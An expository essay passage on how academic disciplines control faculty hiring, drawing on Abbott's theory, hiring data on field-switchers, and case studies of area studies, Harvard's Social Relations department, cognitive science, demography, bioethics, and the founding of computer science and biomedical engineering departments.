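A person's profile from before the job includes everything they had published by then, and people who changed fields took an average of seven years to get from the PhD to a tenure-track post. Someone who finished a chemistry PhD and spent five years as a postdoc learning neuroscience could easily look as if they had always been a neuroscientist. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's data on postdocs, which cover about a quarter of the professors, suggest that this is common. Among people who changed fields and held a postdoc, about a third had moved into their future field by the time they took the postdoc. The finding is therefore better evidence that departments hire people who already do the relevant research than that nobody has to retrain.

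Doctoral research has also grown more interdisciplinary in most fields, according to *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*. The name of a degree may therefore be a weaker guide to its holder's research than it once was.

### The cost of crossing

People who change fields wait an average of 7.1 years after the PhD for a post, compared with 5.4 years for people who stay (a gap of 1.8 years before rounding). The wait is significantly longer in 38 fields and significantly shorter in none. People who change fields are also more likely to have held a postdoc, and they spend longer in postdocs.

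Part of this gap reflects which fields outsiders enter. They are especially common in biomedical fields such as genetics, where everyone waits a long time. In genetics, outsiders wait 10.4 years on average and insiders 10.1. Outsiders wait about four months longer than insiders in political science, one year longer in computer science and more than three years longer in nursing. For many people, the extra wait for entering a given field from outside is therefore well below 1.8 years, although these figures leave out everyone who tried to switch fields and never found a post.

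In the five years after they are hired, people who changed fields publish 6.3 percent more papers than colleagues who stayed in theirs. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared people of the same gender and hiring field, with similar career ages and departments of similar prestige. The difference may arise because hiring committees hold outsiders to a higher standard and so hire unusually productive ones, which would fit Abbott's picture of departments that prefer their own. But the comparison cannot rule out other explanations, such as a difference in what people choose to work on, and counting papers is a crude way to compare researchers.

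### Reconciling the two datasets

The 90 percent from 2004 covers three well-established social sciences, while the 63 percent of professors who stayed in their field in the later data covers all 116 fields, including many small ones that people easily move into and out of. Comparing the two figures directly is therefore misleading. For the same three disciplines, the later data give 78 percent in sociology and economics and 82 percent in political science, which leaves a gap of roughly ten to fifteen points to explain.

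Some of the gap probably comes from Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's finer categories, which treat agricultural economics, criminology and international affairs as separate fields. A criminology PhD who teaches in a sociology department counts as an outsider in their data, but in a survey she might well have described herself as a sociologist with a sociology degree. The survey figures also cover four-year colleges in general, while the later dataset covers only universities that grant PhDs. The gap is therefore not evidence that sociology opened up between 2004 and 2023.

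In computer science, by contrast, the share of professors with degrees in the field is higher in the later data, at 72 percent compared with 58 percent in the survey, even though the finer categories should have lowered it. A natural explanation is that the mathematicians and engineers who staffed the early departments retired. If so, computer science has been turning into the kind of discipline Abbott describes, a few decades after sociology did.

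Abbott's claim holds up well for the large, established disciplines. Around four in five of their professors trained in the discipline, and outsiders tend to come from neighboring fields. The market is also national, as he says. Only 1.9 percent of sociology professors and 1.2 percent of history professors work in the department that trained them, so these departments hire each other's PhDs. In nursing, by contrast, more than a third of professors work where they trained, though the field hires almost entirely from within.

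The data count more against the stronger idea that a field needs a closed labor market to be secure, which is closer to Turner's view than to Abbott's. Public policy and information science have departments at many universities, yet they fill most of their posts with people from other disciplines. The outlook for PhDs from Northfield's imaginary Department of Urban Problems also looks a little less bleak. If departments often hire people who already do their kind of research, a Northfield graduate who has published good sociology might get a job in a sociology department, perhaps after a longer wait.

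It is hard to tell how much less bleak the picture is, because the dataset includes only fields that have departments and people who found jobs. A graduate of the only department of its kind would be in a worse position than a physicist applying to astronomy departments, because astronomy hiring committees have seen plenty of physicists.

### Do applied schools still need the disciplines?

Business schools, communication programs and other applied fields have taken a growing share of students. If they hire their professors from the disciplines, this may not hurt the disciplines much. An economics department may lose students to the business school, but its PhD program can place graduates there. If applied fields train their own professors instead, the disciplines lose those jobs as well as the students.

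Abbott holds that applied schools still depend on the disciplines for faculty, whereas the sociologist Steven Brint thinks they increasingly hire people with applied PhDs. This is part of a larger disagreement about how much the university is changing. Brint (2002) describes the rise of the "practical arts", his term for occupational and professional programs, in the same volume as Abbott's essay on the future of the disciplines. Brint looks at where students are going and sees the arts and sciences losing their central place, while Abbott looks at research and sees mostly inertia, at least in elite universities. They agree that the disciplines are more vulnerable at less prestigious institutions.

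The 2004 survey mostly supports Brint. Jacobs (2013), in *The Contribution of Sociology to the Emergence of Applied and Pre-professional College Majors*, used it to examine applied fields including business, communications and engineering. Most professors in these fields, including nearly 70 percent in communications, had trained in the field they taught, although the shares were lower than in the liberal arts disciplines.

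Communications started out with professors from many disciplines, because hardly anyone had a PhD in it. Sociologists such as Paul Lazarsfeld did some of its founding research, on how people form political opinions. Jacobs found only a handful of PhD programs in communications listed in 1965, but 65 in 2009. The number of bachelor's degrees in the subject rose from just over 10,000 in 1971 to more than 75,000 in 2008. Once the field had its own supply of PhDs, its departments could stop relying on sociologists and psychologists. Jacobs (2014), in *New book — In Defense of Disciplines*, sees the same tendency in criminal justice, social work and education.

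Jacobs also found that younger professors in applied fields were more likely than older ones to have trained in the field, which suggests that these fields were becoming more closed to outsiders. Such age comparisons can mislead, because outsiders take longer to find a post and so will be somewhat older than insiders even in a field that isn't changing. But a delay of a year or two seems too short to explain much of a difference between generations.

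In the later data, the answer depends heavily on the field. In communication, 66 percent of professors trained in the field, or 77 percent if media studies and journalism are included. That is somewhat above the 2004 figure, as Brint would expect, although the two samples are not strictly comparable. Social work and nursing have even fewer professors who trained in other fields. Abbott's view fits economics much better. About 43 percent of the economics PhDs in the dataset who became professors, nearly 1,300 people, work outside economics departments, many in schools of business and public policy.

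Business schools may eventually hire more of their own PhDs, as communications departments came to do. Jacobs notes that the study of large organizations, once a central subject in sociology, has been moving to business schools, partly because they pay more and have better access to companies. Sociologists who move there can train PhD students in management, who can then compete with sociologists for the next opening. Management departments still hire 71 percent of their professors from other fields, though some of these professors have PhDs in related business subjects.

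## What happens to fields that have no departments?

Some fields have journals, conferences, research money and famous members but hardly any departments. Their PhDs have to find posts in other disciplines' departments. Abbott concludes that such fields usually either remain interstitial, surviving between departments in centers, programs and journals, or are reabsorbed, with their topics, people and posts returning to established disciplines. Harvard's Department of Social Relations broke up into its component disciplines after about 25 years, and much of cognitive science has ended up in psychology. Demography and bioethics have lasted for decades with very few departments because other institutions train and pay many of the people who work in them.

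### Why interdisciplinary fields rarely replace disciplines

Abbott's main reason is the job market. Graduates of real interdisciplinary programs can have trouble finding posts, though less than Northfield's hypothetical PhDs in urban problems did. A program whose graduates struggle to find jobs rarely grows enough that other universities feel they need one too.

He also argues that there are far more research problems than possible departments. A university that gave every problem its own department would split into a great many tiny units. Jacobs (2013) makes a similar point in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities* by counting the possible links between fields. A set of n fields has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 fields have 190. They also have 1,140 possible combinations of three. If each field has 20 specialties, the 400 specialties have 79,800 possible pairs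 and more than ten million combinations of three.

These numbers overstate the difficulty, because they include combinations nobody is asking for, such as a department of medieval history and polymer chemistry. A university could pick the thirty problems it cared about most, but its graduates would have a job market only if many other universities picked the same thirty. The list would also soon go out of date. According to Jacobs, Pennsylvania State University had 21 research centers on homeland security in 2011. If it had instead founded a department of homeland security in 2002, it would probably still employ many of the professors it first hired, regardless of how important it now considered the subject.

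Finally, Abbott thinks knowledge built around a problem tends to be less abstract than a discipline's knowledge, which makes it harder to use elsewhere. Someone who has spent ten years on Chicago's housing shortage knows a great deal about the city's zoning boards and landlords, but an economist who has studied the same shortage knows how a limit on prices affects supply, and can apply that to medicines or taxi rides when interest in housing fades.

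Area studies fits this last argument poorly. It is the study of a world region, such as Latin America or South Asia, by people from several disciplines. In *Integrating the social sciences*, the sociologist Craig Calhoun lists several ideas that came out of area studies and spread widely. Benedict Anderson drew on Southeast Asian studies for his theory that nations are "imagined communities", and people now apply that theory to nationalism everywhere. Economists and sociologists developed dependency theory to explain problems specific to Latin America, and it later influenced accounts of the whole world economy.

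Research on a particular place or problem can produce ideas that are useful in many other fields, but people in those fields can use the ideas without hiring anyone from the field that produced them. Calhoun writes that interdisciplinary work without the means to reproduce itself is "at the mercy of disciplines", which may claim it, ignore it or take some of its ideas. This suggests that the lack of a job market matters more than a lack of abstraction.

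### Interdisciplinarity is as old as the disciplines

American universities had only finished building their system of departments by about 1915, and by the mid-1920s foundations and prominent scholars were already trying to break down the barriers between the social sciences. Abbott thinks these dates don't fit the way advocates of interdisciplinary research often present it, as a remedy for disciplines that have grown old and rigid.

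Calhoun traces the first explicit formulation of interdisciplinarity to the discussions that led to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent body founded in 1923 that funds and coordinates research. Charles Merriam, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wanted the social sciences to work together because he thought social behavior was essentially one problem. By 1930 the council's stated policy was to concentrate on social problems that no single discipline could analyze adequately.

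Abbott also claims that disciplines produce interdisciplinarity. Members of a discipline can leave most outside work unread, so economists and sociologists may study marriage for years without learning much from each other. Eventually someone notices and proposes to bring them together. The proposal makes sense only because the two groups trained separately and have different things to offer. An essay published by the SSRC similarly calls interdisciplinarity part of how modern disciplines are made and reshaped.

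The argument about what disciplines miss is also old. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell drew the disciplines as tight clusters of specialties with empty space between them, and proposed that specialties should overlap evenly, like the scales of a fish. Jacobs (2013), in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, points out that Campbell never listed the important topics that had fallen into the gaps. In the same volume as Campbell's essay, the psychologist Stanley Milgram wrote about the small-world problem, which he had studied and which asks how many acquaintances it takes to link two strangers. He reported that city planners, historians, political scientists and several other groups all felt free to work on it.

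Jacobs agrees with Milgram that disciplines tend to overlap rather than leave large gaps, and the study of education, which half a dozen disciplines share, is good evidence for this. The overlap also helps explain why new interdisciplinary fields find it hard to get established. A new field could settle in a large gap without much competition, but a field of poverty studies would have to compete from the start with economists and sociologists who already study poverty and have departments.

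### Other theories of how fields form and last

Stephen Turner, who compares disciplines to cartels, allows that interdisciplinary work may have its own funders and goals, though Abbott's account can make interdisciplinary fields look like failed disciplines. For example, a health ministry that pays doctors, economists and psychologists to study smoking wants fewer people to smoke. If their advice helps, the project has succeeded, even if they all go back to their departments afterward.

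Money can draw researchers away from their usual subjects. Raymond Mack, another contributor to the 1969 volume that Jacobs discusses, admitted with some embarrassment that "research emphases in social science tend to go where the money is". He mentioned medical sociology and the study of poverty. But a funder can lose interest much faster than a university can close a department.

Richard Whitley, a sociologist of science and organizations, questions how much control disciplines still have. His book *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) treats a scientific field as an organization in which people work for reputation. In a traditional discipline such as chemistry, the same people judge papers, train new researchers and decide who gets jobs. Whitley argues that in much of the natural sciences, different groups now hold these kinds of control. A researcher might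 train in a chemistry department, build her reputation among cancer researchers, and work at a medical school on a grant from a health agency.

The high share of outsiders in biological sciences departments gives Whitley some support, though the hiring data divide biology so finely that many of these people count as outsiders despite coming from closely related fields. Abbott was writing mainly about the social sciences and humanities, where large grants and outside employers are less important, so he and Whitley could both be right about the fields they know best.

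Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist of knowledge, calls disciplines "holding patterns" of inquiry, like the circles aircraft fly while waiting to land. He means that disciplines are artificial and temporary, and that people read too much into them. Abbott doesn't claim that the disciplines divide up knowledge correctly either. The two disagree mainly about how easily anyone could change the pattern, which Abbott thinks is harder than Fuller does. The pattern has lasted since about 1915, which supports Abbott's view.

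Scott Frickel and Neil Gross's *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005) explains where new fields and schools of thought come from by comparing them to social movements. In this account, a group pursues a program of research despite resistance from colleagues. Such a movement is more likely to start when prestigious researchers are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field. To succeed, it needs jobs, money, and places where members can recruit newcomers, such as laboratories and graduate programs. It also has to present its ideas in a way that appeals to potential members.

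These conditions rarely come together for long, so on this account new fields arise in bursts. Frickel studied the field of genetic toxicology, which examines how chemicals damage genes. It formed quickly around 1970. A group of geneticists worried about chemicals in food, drugs and the environment founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in 1969.

This theory is more compatible with Abbott's than it may seem. Frickel and Gross count jobs among the resources a movement needs, and Abbott doesn't deny that new fields sometimes appear. He explains why the list of disciplines usually stays the same, while Frickel and Gross describe what has to happen for it to change. They differ on how much a well-led movement can achieve before it has a job market.

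### What research centers can and cannot do

Universities house much of their interdisciplinary research in centers. Jacobs counted 140 centers on Northwestern University's websites and 77 on Princeton's. The top 25 American research universities averaged more than 100 each, and most of these centers described themselves as interdisciplinary in some way. The exact numbers depend on whether one counts a center inside a larger institute separately.

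Centers are popular partly because a professor can join one without leaving a department. Jacobs found that over 80 percent of the full professors in the top ten sociology departments listed a second affiliation, often with an interdisciplinary center or program. A university can also open a center when money arrives and close it when the money runs out. Duke University did not renew most of its interdisciplinary initiatives after five years, according to research by Roger Geiger and Creso Sá that Jacobs cites. Closing centers this way may be good management, but a center that lasts five years cannot reliably support a PhD student until graduation.

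Area studies was well funded, but it usually depended on departments to hire its professors. The SSRC founded a committee on the subject in 1946, when American officials and scholars worried that the country knew too little about other regions. The Ford Foundation began a fellowship program in 1950 and put nearly $300 million into area studies, and the federal government also contributed large sums. Universities used the money to set up centers for different regions. These centers could support research, but Calhoun notes that they usually could not appoint their own faculty, because that right belonged to the departments.

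This worked well while universities were expanding. A political science department with several vacancies could easily give one to a specialist on Latin America. After the recession of the mid-1970s, jobs became scarce, and departments increasingly expected candidates to have published in their own discipline. Area studies programs also received a smaller share of funding. Financial aid for graduate students shifted toward teaching assistantships, which departments controlled. Economists largely left area studies, and sociologists and political scientists followed to varying degrees.

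Area studies survived. A few universities had given it departments, and at the others its centers continued with a larger share of people from the humanities. Calhoun sees new uses for the centers as universities recruit more students and build more partnerships abroad. But Ford's money had paid for research and training without giving the field control over professorships, and that lack of control mattered most when professorships were hard to get.

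In an early-2000s study published by the SSRC, researchers at interdisciplinary centers spent about half of their working time on center activities. About 83 percent said that their relationships with other members had improved their research agendas. Yet about 30 percent felt that the affiliation had not helped their careers or had hindered them, and one postdoc feared having committed "a little bit of career suicide".

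The 30 percent figure combines people who saw no benefit with people who saw harm, so it does not show how common the harm was. Still, half of a researcher's working time is a lot to give to an organization that may have no say in whether they get tenure. The study also found that many self-described co-investigators on interdisciplinary projects did their own parts in near isolation. Small centers produced more collaborations that created new knowledge than large ones did.

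### Harvard's Department of Social Relations

In 1946, Harvard tried putting several disciplines in one department. The sociologist Talcott Parsons led the effort with the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn and the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Murray. Their Department of Social Relations took in all of sociology, the social side of anthropology, and the social and clinical parts of psychology. The experimental psychologists stayed in the psychology department, and the archaeologists and physical anthropologists stayed in anthropology.

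The new department had almost everything that Frickel and Gross think a movement needs. Its founders were prestigious and unhappy with the existing divisions, Harvard gave it posts and students, and foundations supported its research. It also had more control over hiring than interdisciplinary units usually have, because it was a real department with its own faculty lines.

Parsons also wanted the department to share a common theory. He and a group of colleagues and visitors spent much of 1949 and 1950 working on one, with money from the Carnegie Corporation, and published it in 1951 as *Toward a General Theory of Action*. Not everyone in the department accepted the theory. George Homans, another of its sociologists, objected to any suggestion that his colleagues should treat the book as official doctrine.

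The department was very successful at training students. Clifford Geertz, Neil Smelser and Stanley Milgram all took their PhDs there and became famous, Geertz as an anthropologist, Smelser as a sociologist and Milgram as a psychologist. Graduate students specialized and took their degrees in one of the component fields, so they could apply for jobs in ordinary departments, as people with an anthropology PhD from Arizona State can today.

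This arrangement protected the students but did nothing to create a discipline of social relations. The graduates joined departments of sociology, anthropology and psychology, which kept hiring within their own disciplines. Few universities copied Harvard. Johns Hopkins founded a Department of Social Relations in 1959, but it later became a department of sociology.

Harvard's department gradually lost the people who had most wanted it. Kluckhohn died in 1960, as did Samuel Stouffer, who ran the department's research laboratory, and Allport died in 1967. Their younger colleagues had built their reputations in single disciplines and had less reason to care about the original project. The sociologists left to form their own department in 1970. The experiment was over by about 1972, when the anthropologists had returned to anthropology and the remaining psychologists had rejoined the experimental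 psychologists.

The department's PhD graduates had excellent job prospects, so a lack of jobs cannot explain why it ended. It seems to have broken up because its professors remained tied to their separate disciplines. A sociologist at Harvard depended on other sociologists for reputation, outside job offers and advice on whom to hire, but had to share decisions about posts with psychologists who depended on different people. The department's size and internal quarrels probably mattered too. One case cannot show how much each factor mattered, but it does show that faculty positions at a single rich university are not enough to establish a field.

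### Cognitive science

Cognitive science is the study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and anthropologists. It grew out of the idea, popular from the 1950s, that thinking is a kind of computation. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded it heavily in the late 1970s, and its main journal, *Cognitive Science*, began in 1977.

*Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, written before 2000, reported that leading universities and colleges had established more than 40 undergraduate programs in cognitive science, most of them shared between departments. But *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education* (Lombrozo, 2025) notes that few universities have a cognitive science department, and even those that do often rely on courses from related departments. Lombrozo directs Princeton's cognitive science program and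 is a professor in the university's psychology department.

Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tested whether the field had become more than a meeting place for separate disciplines. They distinguished a multidisciplinary field, in which several disciplines work on a subject side by side, from an interdisciplinary one with its own theories and methods. They used four indicators:

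- the departments of the authors who published in *Cognitive Science*
- the journals linked to it by citations in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- the fields in which cognitive science faculty had earned their PhDs
- the courses that North American universities required for a bachelor's degree in the subject

The two indicators based on the journal showed that psychology had come to dominate it, and Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field's research. The other two indicators showed little agreement on what a cognitive scientist should know. Only eight institutions, or 24 percent, required more than half of the coursework to be explicitly about cognitive science, according to a chart from the study, reproduced in Goldrick (2025). Anthropology was one of the founding disciplines, but none of the faculty had trained in it and no program required a course in it.

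The disagreement over courses matters more to Abbott's argument than the journal does. A history department in Texas can hire a historian from Iowa partly because both know what an introductory history course covers. If every university defines cognitive science differently, a hiring committee learns much less from a degree in it. The lack of a common curriculum makes a national job market harder to create, and without that market universities have little reason to agree on a curriculum.

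Several cognitive scientists published replies in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, a second journal run by the same society. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Bender (2019) accepted that psychology was overrepresented and that the figures on training were discouraging, but thought the picture depended too much on one journal. She searched the titles and keywords of articles in the themed issues from *Topics*' first ten years. About 12 percent of the articles dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods, and 13 of the 42 themes included some anthropology.

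This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the editors of *Topics* deliberately seek out work from beyond the mainstream. The theme with the most contributions was anthropology's role in cognitive science, so some of the 12 percent is discussion of why there is so little anthropology in the field. Bender's criticism of the citation data is stronger. She points to a *Cognitive Science* article that cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists publish much of their work in books and in other fields' journals. A count based on anthropology journals would miss nearly all of the anthropological sources.

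She also notes that there are tens or even hundreds of times as many psychologists as anthropologists who might contribute. If the ratio were fifty to one and both groups were equally keen to contribute, the journal would still publish fifty psychologists for every anthropologist. Psychology may therefore dominate the journal because it is much larger than the other disciplines that share the field, rather than because psychologists have pushed anyone out.

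Other replies rejected the standard itself. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, denied that the field needed a unified theory. Schunn found flaws in how the study grouped journals by citations, and doubted that uniform training programs would be good for an interdisciplinary field. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, wrote that cognitive science was thriving in both research and education.

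These replies make a reasonable case that cognitive science is worthwhile as it is, but they do less to show that it can support its own academic careers. A field can be intellectually lively and still depend on psychology departments for most of its jobs, in which case psychologists will decide which parts of it to keep.

Reabsorption can also be a sign that a field's ideas have been accepted. Behavioral economics began when psychologists, especially Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, studied how people actually make choices. Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002. By 2013, Jacobs reports, the American Economic Association listed behavioral economics among its 891 subspecialties, though not yet among its 20 main areas or 134 specialties. An economist can now build a career on these ideas without leaving economics, which should satisfy people who care about the ideas but not those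 who had hoped for departments of behavioral economics.

### Demography

Demography is the study of populations, especially births, deaths and migration. It has professional associations, journals, textbooks and distinctive methods. According to Jacobs, it also has very few departments, almost no undergraduate majors and only a handful of PhD programs under its own name. Berkeley has a demography department, but most American demographers who want to be professors look for jobs in sociology.

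Demographers get much of their training at university population centers. Princeton's Office of Population Research opened in 1936, and many other large universities now have similar centers. A typical student at a center is working toward a PhD in sociology or economics. She learns her discipline from her department and demographic methods from the center, where she also meets demographers from other departments. Because her PhD is in an established discipline, she can then apply for jobs in that discipline's departments.

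Much of the money has come from the federal government. For decades, the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, part of the National Institutes of Health, has given population centers grants for shared staff and computing. It also pays stipends to some of their PhD students and postdocs. This support has lasted much longer than a typical foundation program, but it still depends on a few officials and on Congress.

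Statistical agencies are an unusually dependable source of jobs for demographers outside universities. The US Constitution requires a census every ten years, so the government needs people who can count a population and estimate how it will change. Jacobs mentions the Census Bureau and the World Health Organization as employers. A demographer who cannot find a professorship can therefore often still work in the field, which helps make a PhD in demography less risky.

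These employers want much the same skills, which gives the field some of the unity that a common major would provide. One basic method is the life table, which uses the death rate at each age to calculate how long people can expect to live. A demographer at the Census Bureau can judge another demographer's life table regardless of where either of them trained. Such methods are abstract and easy to apply to new problems, so demography is another sign that portable knowledge alone does not get a field its own departments. Jacobs's explanation, that demography is too narrow for every college to need it, fits better.

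The reproduction ratio would make demography look close to extinction, because it counts only professors whose students become professors in the same field. But a demographer in one sociology department can train a student who later replaces a demographer in another. Demography survives in the sociology job market as long as enough sociology departments want a demographer. When one retires, her colleagues may prefer to hire a specialist in culture or inequality, and demographers in other departments have no vote in that decision.

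### Bioethics

Bioethics studies moral questions in medicine and biological research, such as when doctors may stop treatment and what researchers must tell the people they experiment on. It took its modern form in the United States around 1970, and its first important institutions were research centers rather than departments. The Hastings Center, an independent nonprofit, opened in 1969, and Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971.

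Law and regulation soon created a steady demand for the work. In 1972, the press revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. Under the rules that followed, most federally funded research on people has to pass review by an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether a study protects its participants. In the early 1990s, the main organization that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a way to handle ethical disputes, and many hospitals set up ethics committees or consultation services.

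Medical schools became the main academic employers of bioethicists because they needed people to teach ethics to future doctors. A few have bioethics departments, but many put their ethicists in small centers or in departments of medicine. A medical school can pay them from hospital income and research grants as well as tuition, so their jobs depend much less on attracting undergraduate majors. Science agencies have also funded bioethics research. The American part of the Human Genome Project, for example, set aside 3 to 5 percent of its budget to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications.

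Most people who entered bioethics already had another profession. A philosopher, lawyer or doctor could move into the field after a fellowship or a master's degree, and could go back if it didn't work out. The lack of a bioethics job market was therefore less risky for them than for someone with only a bioethics PhD. Universities could also staff the field without first training many bioethics PhDs.

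However, the law can require ethical review without requiring anyone to hire bioethicists. Federal rules require a review board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution, but none of them has to be a bioethicist. *Ethics Consultation in United States Hospitals* (2007), a national survey by Ellen Fox and colleagues, found that 81 percent of hospitals had an ethics consultation service. Only about 5 percent of the people who did the consultations had completed a fellowship or degree program in bioethics. Most of the consultants were doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains or administrators.

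Bioethics therefore has plenty of work but weak jurisdiction, Abbott's term for a group's recognized control over a kind of work. The field's professional society, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, introduced a certificate for hospital ethics consultants in 2018. Applicants need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, so a nurse or chaplain with that experience can qualify without a degree in bioethics.

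## How have new fields won departments of their own?

Purdue University opened the first American computer science department in 1962, and by 1970 dozens of other universities had one. Biomedical engineering roughly tripled its number of departments between the early 1990s and 2006, largely with one foundation's money. Students went on strike for Black studies in the late 1960s and won departments. These cases appear to contradict Abbott, who expects new fields to stay between departments or return to them. In each case, though, older disciplines supplied the first professors and many universities created posts at about the same time, so nobody in these fields was as isolated as a graduate of Northfield's Department of Urban Problems.

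### How often fields grow, shrink or vanish

Large fields rarely grow or shrink much. Brint and colleagues define a core field as one that at least half of four-year colleges offered in both 1980 and 2000. Eighteen fields met this standard, including biology, economics, philosophy and music. None grew by more than 8 percent over the twenty years, and only physical education shrank by more than that.

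Smaller fields changed much more. The table gives some of the counts for the study's 286 colleges, next to the number of bachelor's degrees awarded nationally. Each appearance of a field in a department, school or interdisciplinary degree program counts as a "place", so one college can have several places in the same field.

| Field | Places, 1980 | Places, 2000 | Degrees, 1980 | Degrees, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
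| Computer and information science | 136 | 274 | 9,965 | 35,713 |
| Computer engineering | 9 | 46 | 0 | 4,853 |
| Women's and gender studies | 47 | 170 | 0 | 763 |
| Ethnic studies | 265 | 496 | 984 | 3,495 |
| Communications | 210 | 234 | 18,344 | 46,467 |
| Industrial engineering | 77 | 60 | 2,975 | 6,056 |

(The zeros for 1980 probably mean that federal statistics had no separate category for these degrees yet.)

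Student numbers and places often rose together. Across 87 fields, the rank correlation between their growth was 0.62, though industrial engineering lost 17 places while its degrees doubled. Growth in places also correlated with growth in gifts of $100,000 to $1 million, at 0.57. For gifts above $1 million, the correlation was only 0.30 and not statistically significant. Brint and colleagues suggest that very large gifts do less to spread a field across the country because they go to a few wealthy institutions.

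When a field shrinks, its subject matter often survives under another name. Between 1980 and 2000, the number of botany departments in the sample fell from 27 to 13 and zoology departments from 24 to 9, while molecular and cell biology departments rose from 8 to 22. Universities still studied plants and animals, but they had reorganized biology around processes that different organisms share, and many botanists presumably kept their jobs in departments with new names.

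The number of professors in a department changes even more slowly. Cantwell and colleagues followed departments at 330 research universities from 2009 to 2018 and found that a department's size most often stayed the same from one year to the next. The next most common outcome was a gain or loss of one person, and few departments gained or lost more than five. Publishing helped departments grow slightly. By the study's estimates, an average department of 28 people would have to publish about 80 articles in a year to have a 29th professor two years later.

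In national data, Cantwell and colleagues also found no link between the number of bachelor's degrees in a discipline and its later faculty numbers. This finding and the correlation of 0.62 can both hold, because Brint and colleagues counted colleges rather than professors. A college that opens a computer science department with three professors adds one to their count, and hiring thirty more adds nothing. Cantwell and colleagues also looked only a year or two ahead, and their national figures combined English, history and philosophy into a single category. Student demand may help a field win new departments without quickly increasing their size.

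### Computer science

Computer science started out inside other departments. At Stanford, the mathematician George Forsythe and a colleague set up a division of computer science within the mathematics department in 1961, according to a timeline from the Jio Institute. Princeton's first computer science program was in the electrical engineering department, and a history in Communications of the ACM dates the separate computer science department to 1985.

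Even Purdue's department was only partly independent at first. It shared a division with mathematics and statistics, according to Rice and Rosen's *History of the Department*. Each of the three departments set its own degree requirements, but they shared one graduate committee and one system of PhD qualifying exams. Purdue's new department had five teachers in its first year, who together could offer more than twenty courses.

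Most of those courses were for graduate students. Undergraduates could take a programming course and later an option within the mathematics major, but Purdue had no bachelor's degree in computer science until 1967. The University of Pittsburgh started its master's program in 1966, its PhD in 1970 and its bachelor's degree in 1974. This order was typical, according to the university's history of the department.

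That order does not fit well with Abbott's loop, in which a major helps a department win posts. Research money is part of the explanation. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts federal spending on computer science research at less than $10 million in 1960 and almost $1 billion in 1995. Federal agencies supplied the vast majority of universities' research funds in the field and, according to the Council, paid for most of the research equipment in computer science and electrical engineering departments.

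But universities still had to believe that the subject would last longer than the grants. At NC State, a statistician proposed a department in 1960 without success. Five years later, a committee with members from six departments, including economics and chemical engineering, looked at what Cornell, Purdue and UCLA were doing and reported a rapidly growing demand for people with university training in computing. By then other universities were founding departments too, so a university that started one risked its graduates' careers much less than Northfield did.

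The first computer science PhDs had little trouble finding work. Mary Kenneth Keller, a Catholic nun, earned the University of Wisconsin's first PhD in the field in 1965, a year after its department opened. She then founded a computer science department at Clarke College, her religious order's school in Iowa, and led it for about twenty years. Other graduates could choose between universities and companies.

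By the end of the 1970s, computer science had more open academic positions than new PhDs to fill them. According to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*, which draws on a 1981 report, departments in the United States and Canada produced 248 computer science PhDs in 1979. Fewer than 100 of those graduates chose academic careers, although more than 650 positions were open.

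The reproduction ratio makes computer science look healthier than it was. The United States had 837 computer science professors with PhDs in 1979. At that year's rate, a professor who worked for twenty years would train about six PhDs, at most 40 percent of whom would become professors. The ratio would be as high as 2.4, before subtracting anyone who joined another field's department. Yet the number of professors had grown by only 32 since 1975. Some new PhDs must have gone to colleges outside the count, and companies were hiring away professors who had worked for far less than twenty years. Meanwhile, student demand was rising by 15 to 20 percent a year.

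At Purdue, 80 to 100 freshmen a year chose computer science in the early 1970s, and more than 500 did in 1981. The administration offered the department more posts. Rice and Rosen call this offer "completely safe", because the department couldn't fill the posts it already had. One advanced course had about 150 students and a single half-time grader.

Colleges recruited many of the computer science teachers they needed from other disciplines. In the summer of 1984, nearly 400 professors from mathematics, physics, chemistry and other fields attended courses to learn to teach computing. Some programs took three years part-time, and one took two weeks. None of the 13 computer science professors at Southeast Missouri State University had a doctorate in the subject, and the chairman said the department couldn't have afforded professors who did.

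This retraining may also help explain why computer science looked more open to outsiders in the 2004 survey than in the later hiring data. According to Stanford University, outsiders filled most posts at less prestigious universities and liberal arts colleges, while people with formal training still dominated research universities. The later data leave out colleges without PhD programs, so retirements may explain only part of the change.

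Even with this help, many departments had to turn students away. At Berkeley in the mid-1980s, only students with perfect grades could enter the electrical engineering and computer science major. Nationally, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees fell 42 percent from its peak by 1994. The departments survived because by then they had far more students than they could teach and nobody could plausibly return the subject to mathematics departments.

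### Biomedical engineering

Biomedical engineers apply engineering to medicine, for example by designing artificial joints or improving medical scanners. Universities were teaching the subject in the 1960s. Money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped start an undergraduate program at Duke University, and Duke's *Our History* dates the department that followed to 1971, with five professors and five PhD students. The next year, the undergraduate program became the country's first accredited major in biomedical engineering, with 16 students.

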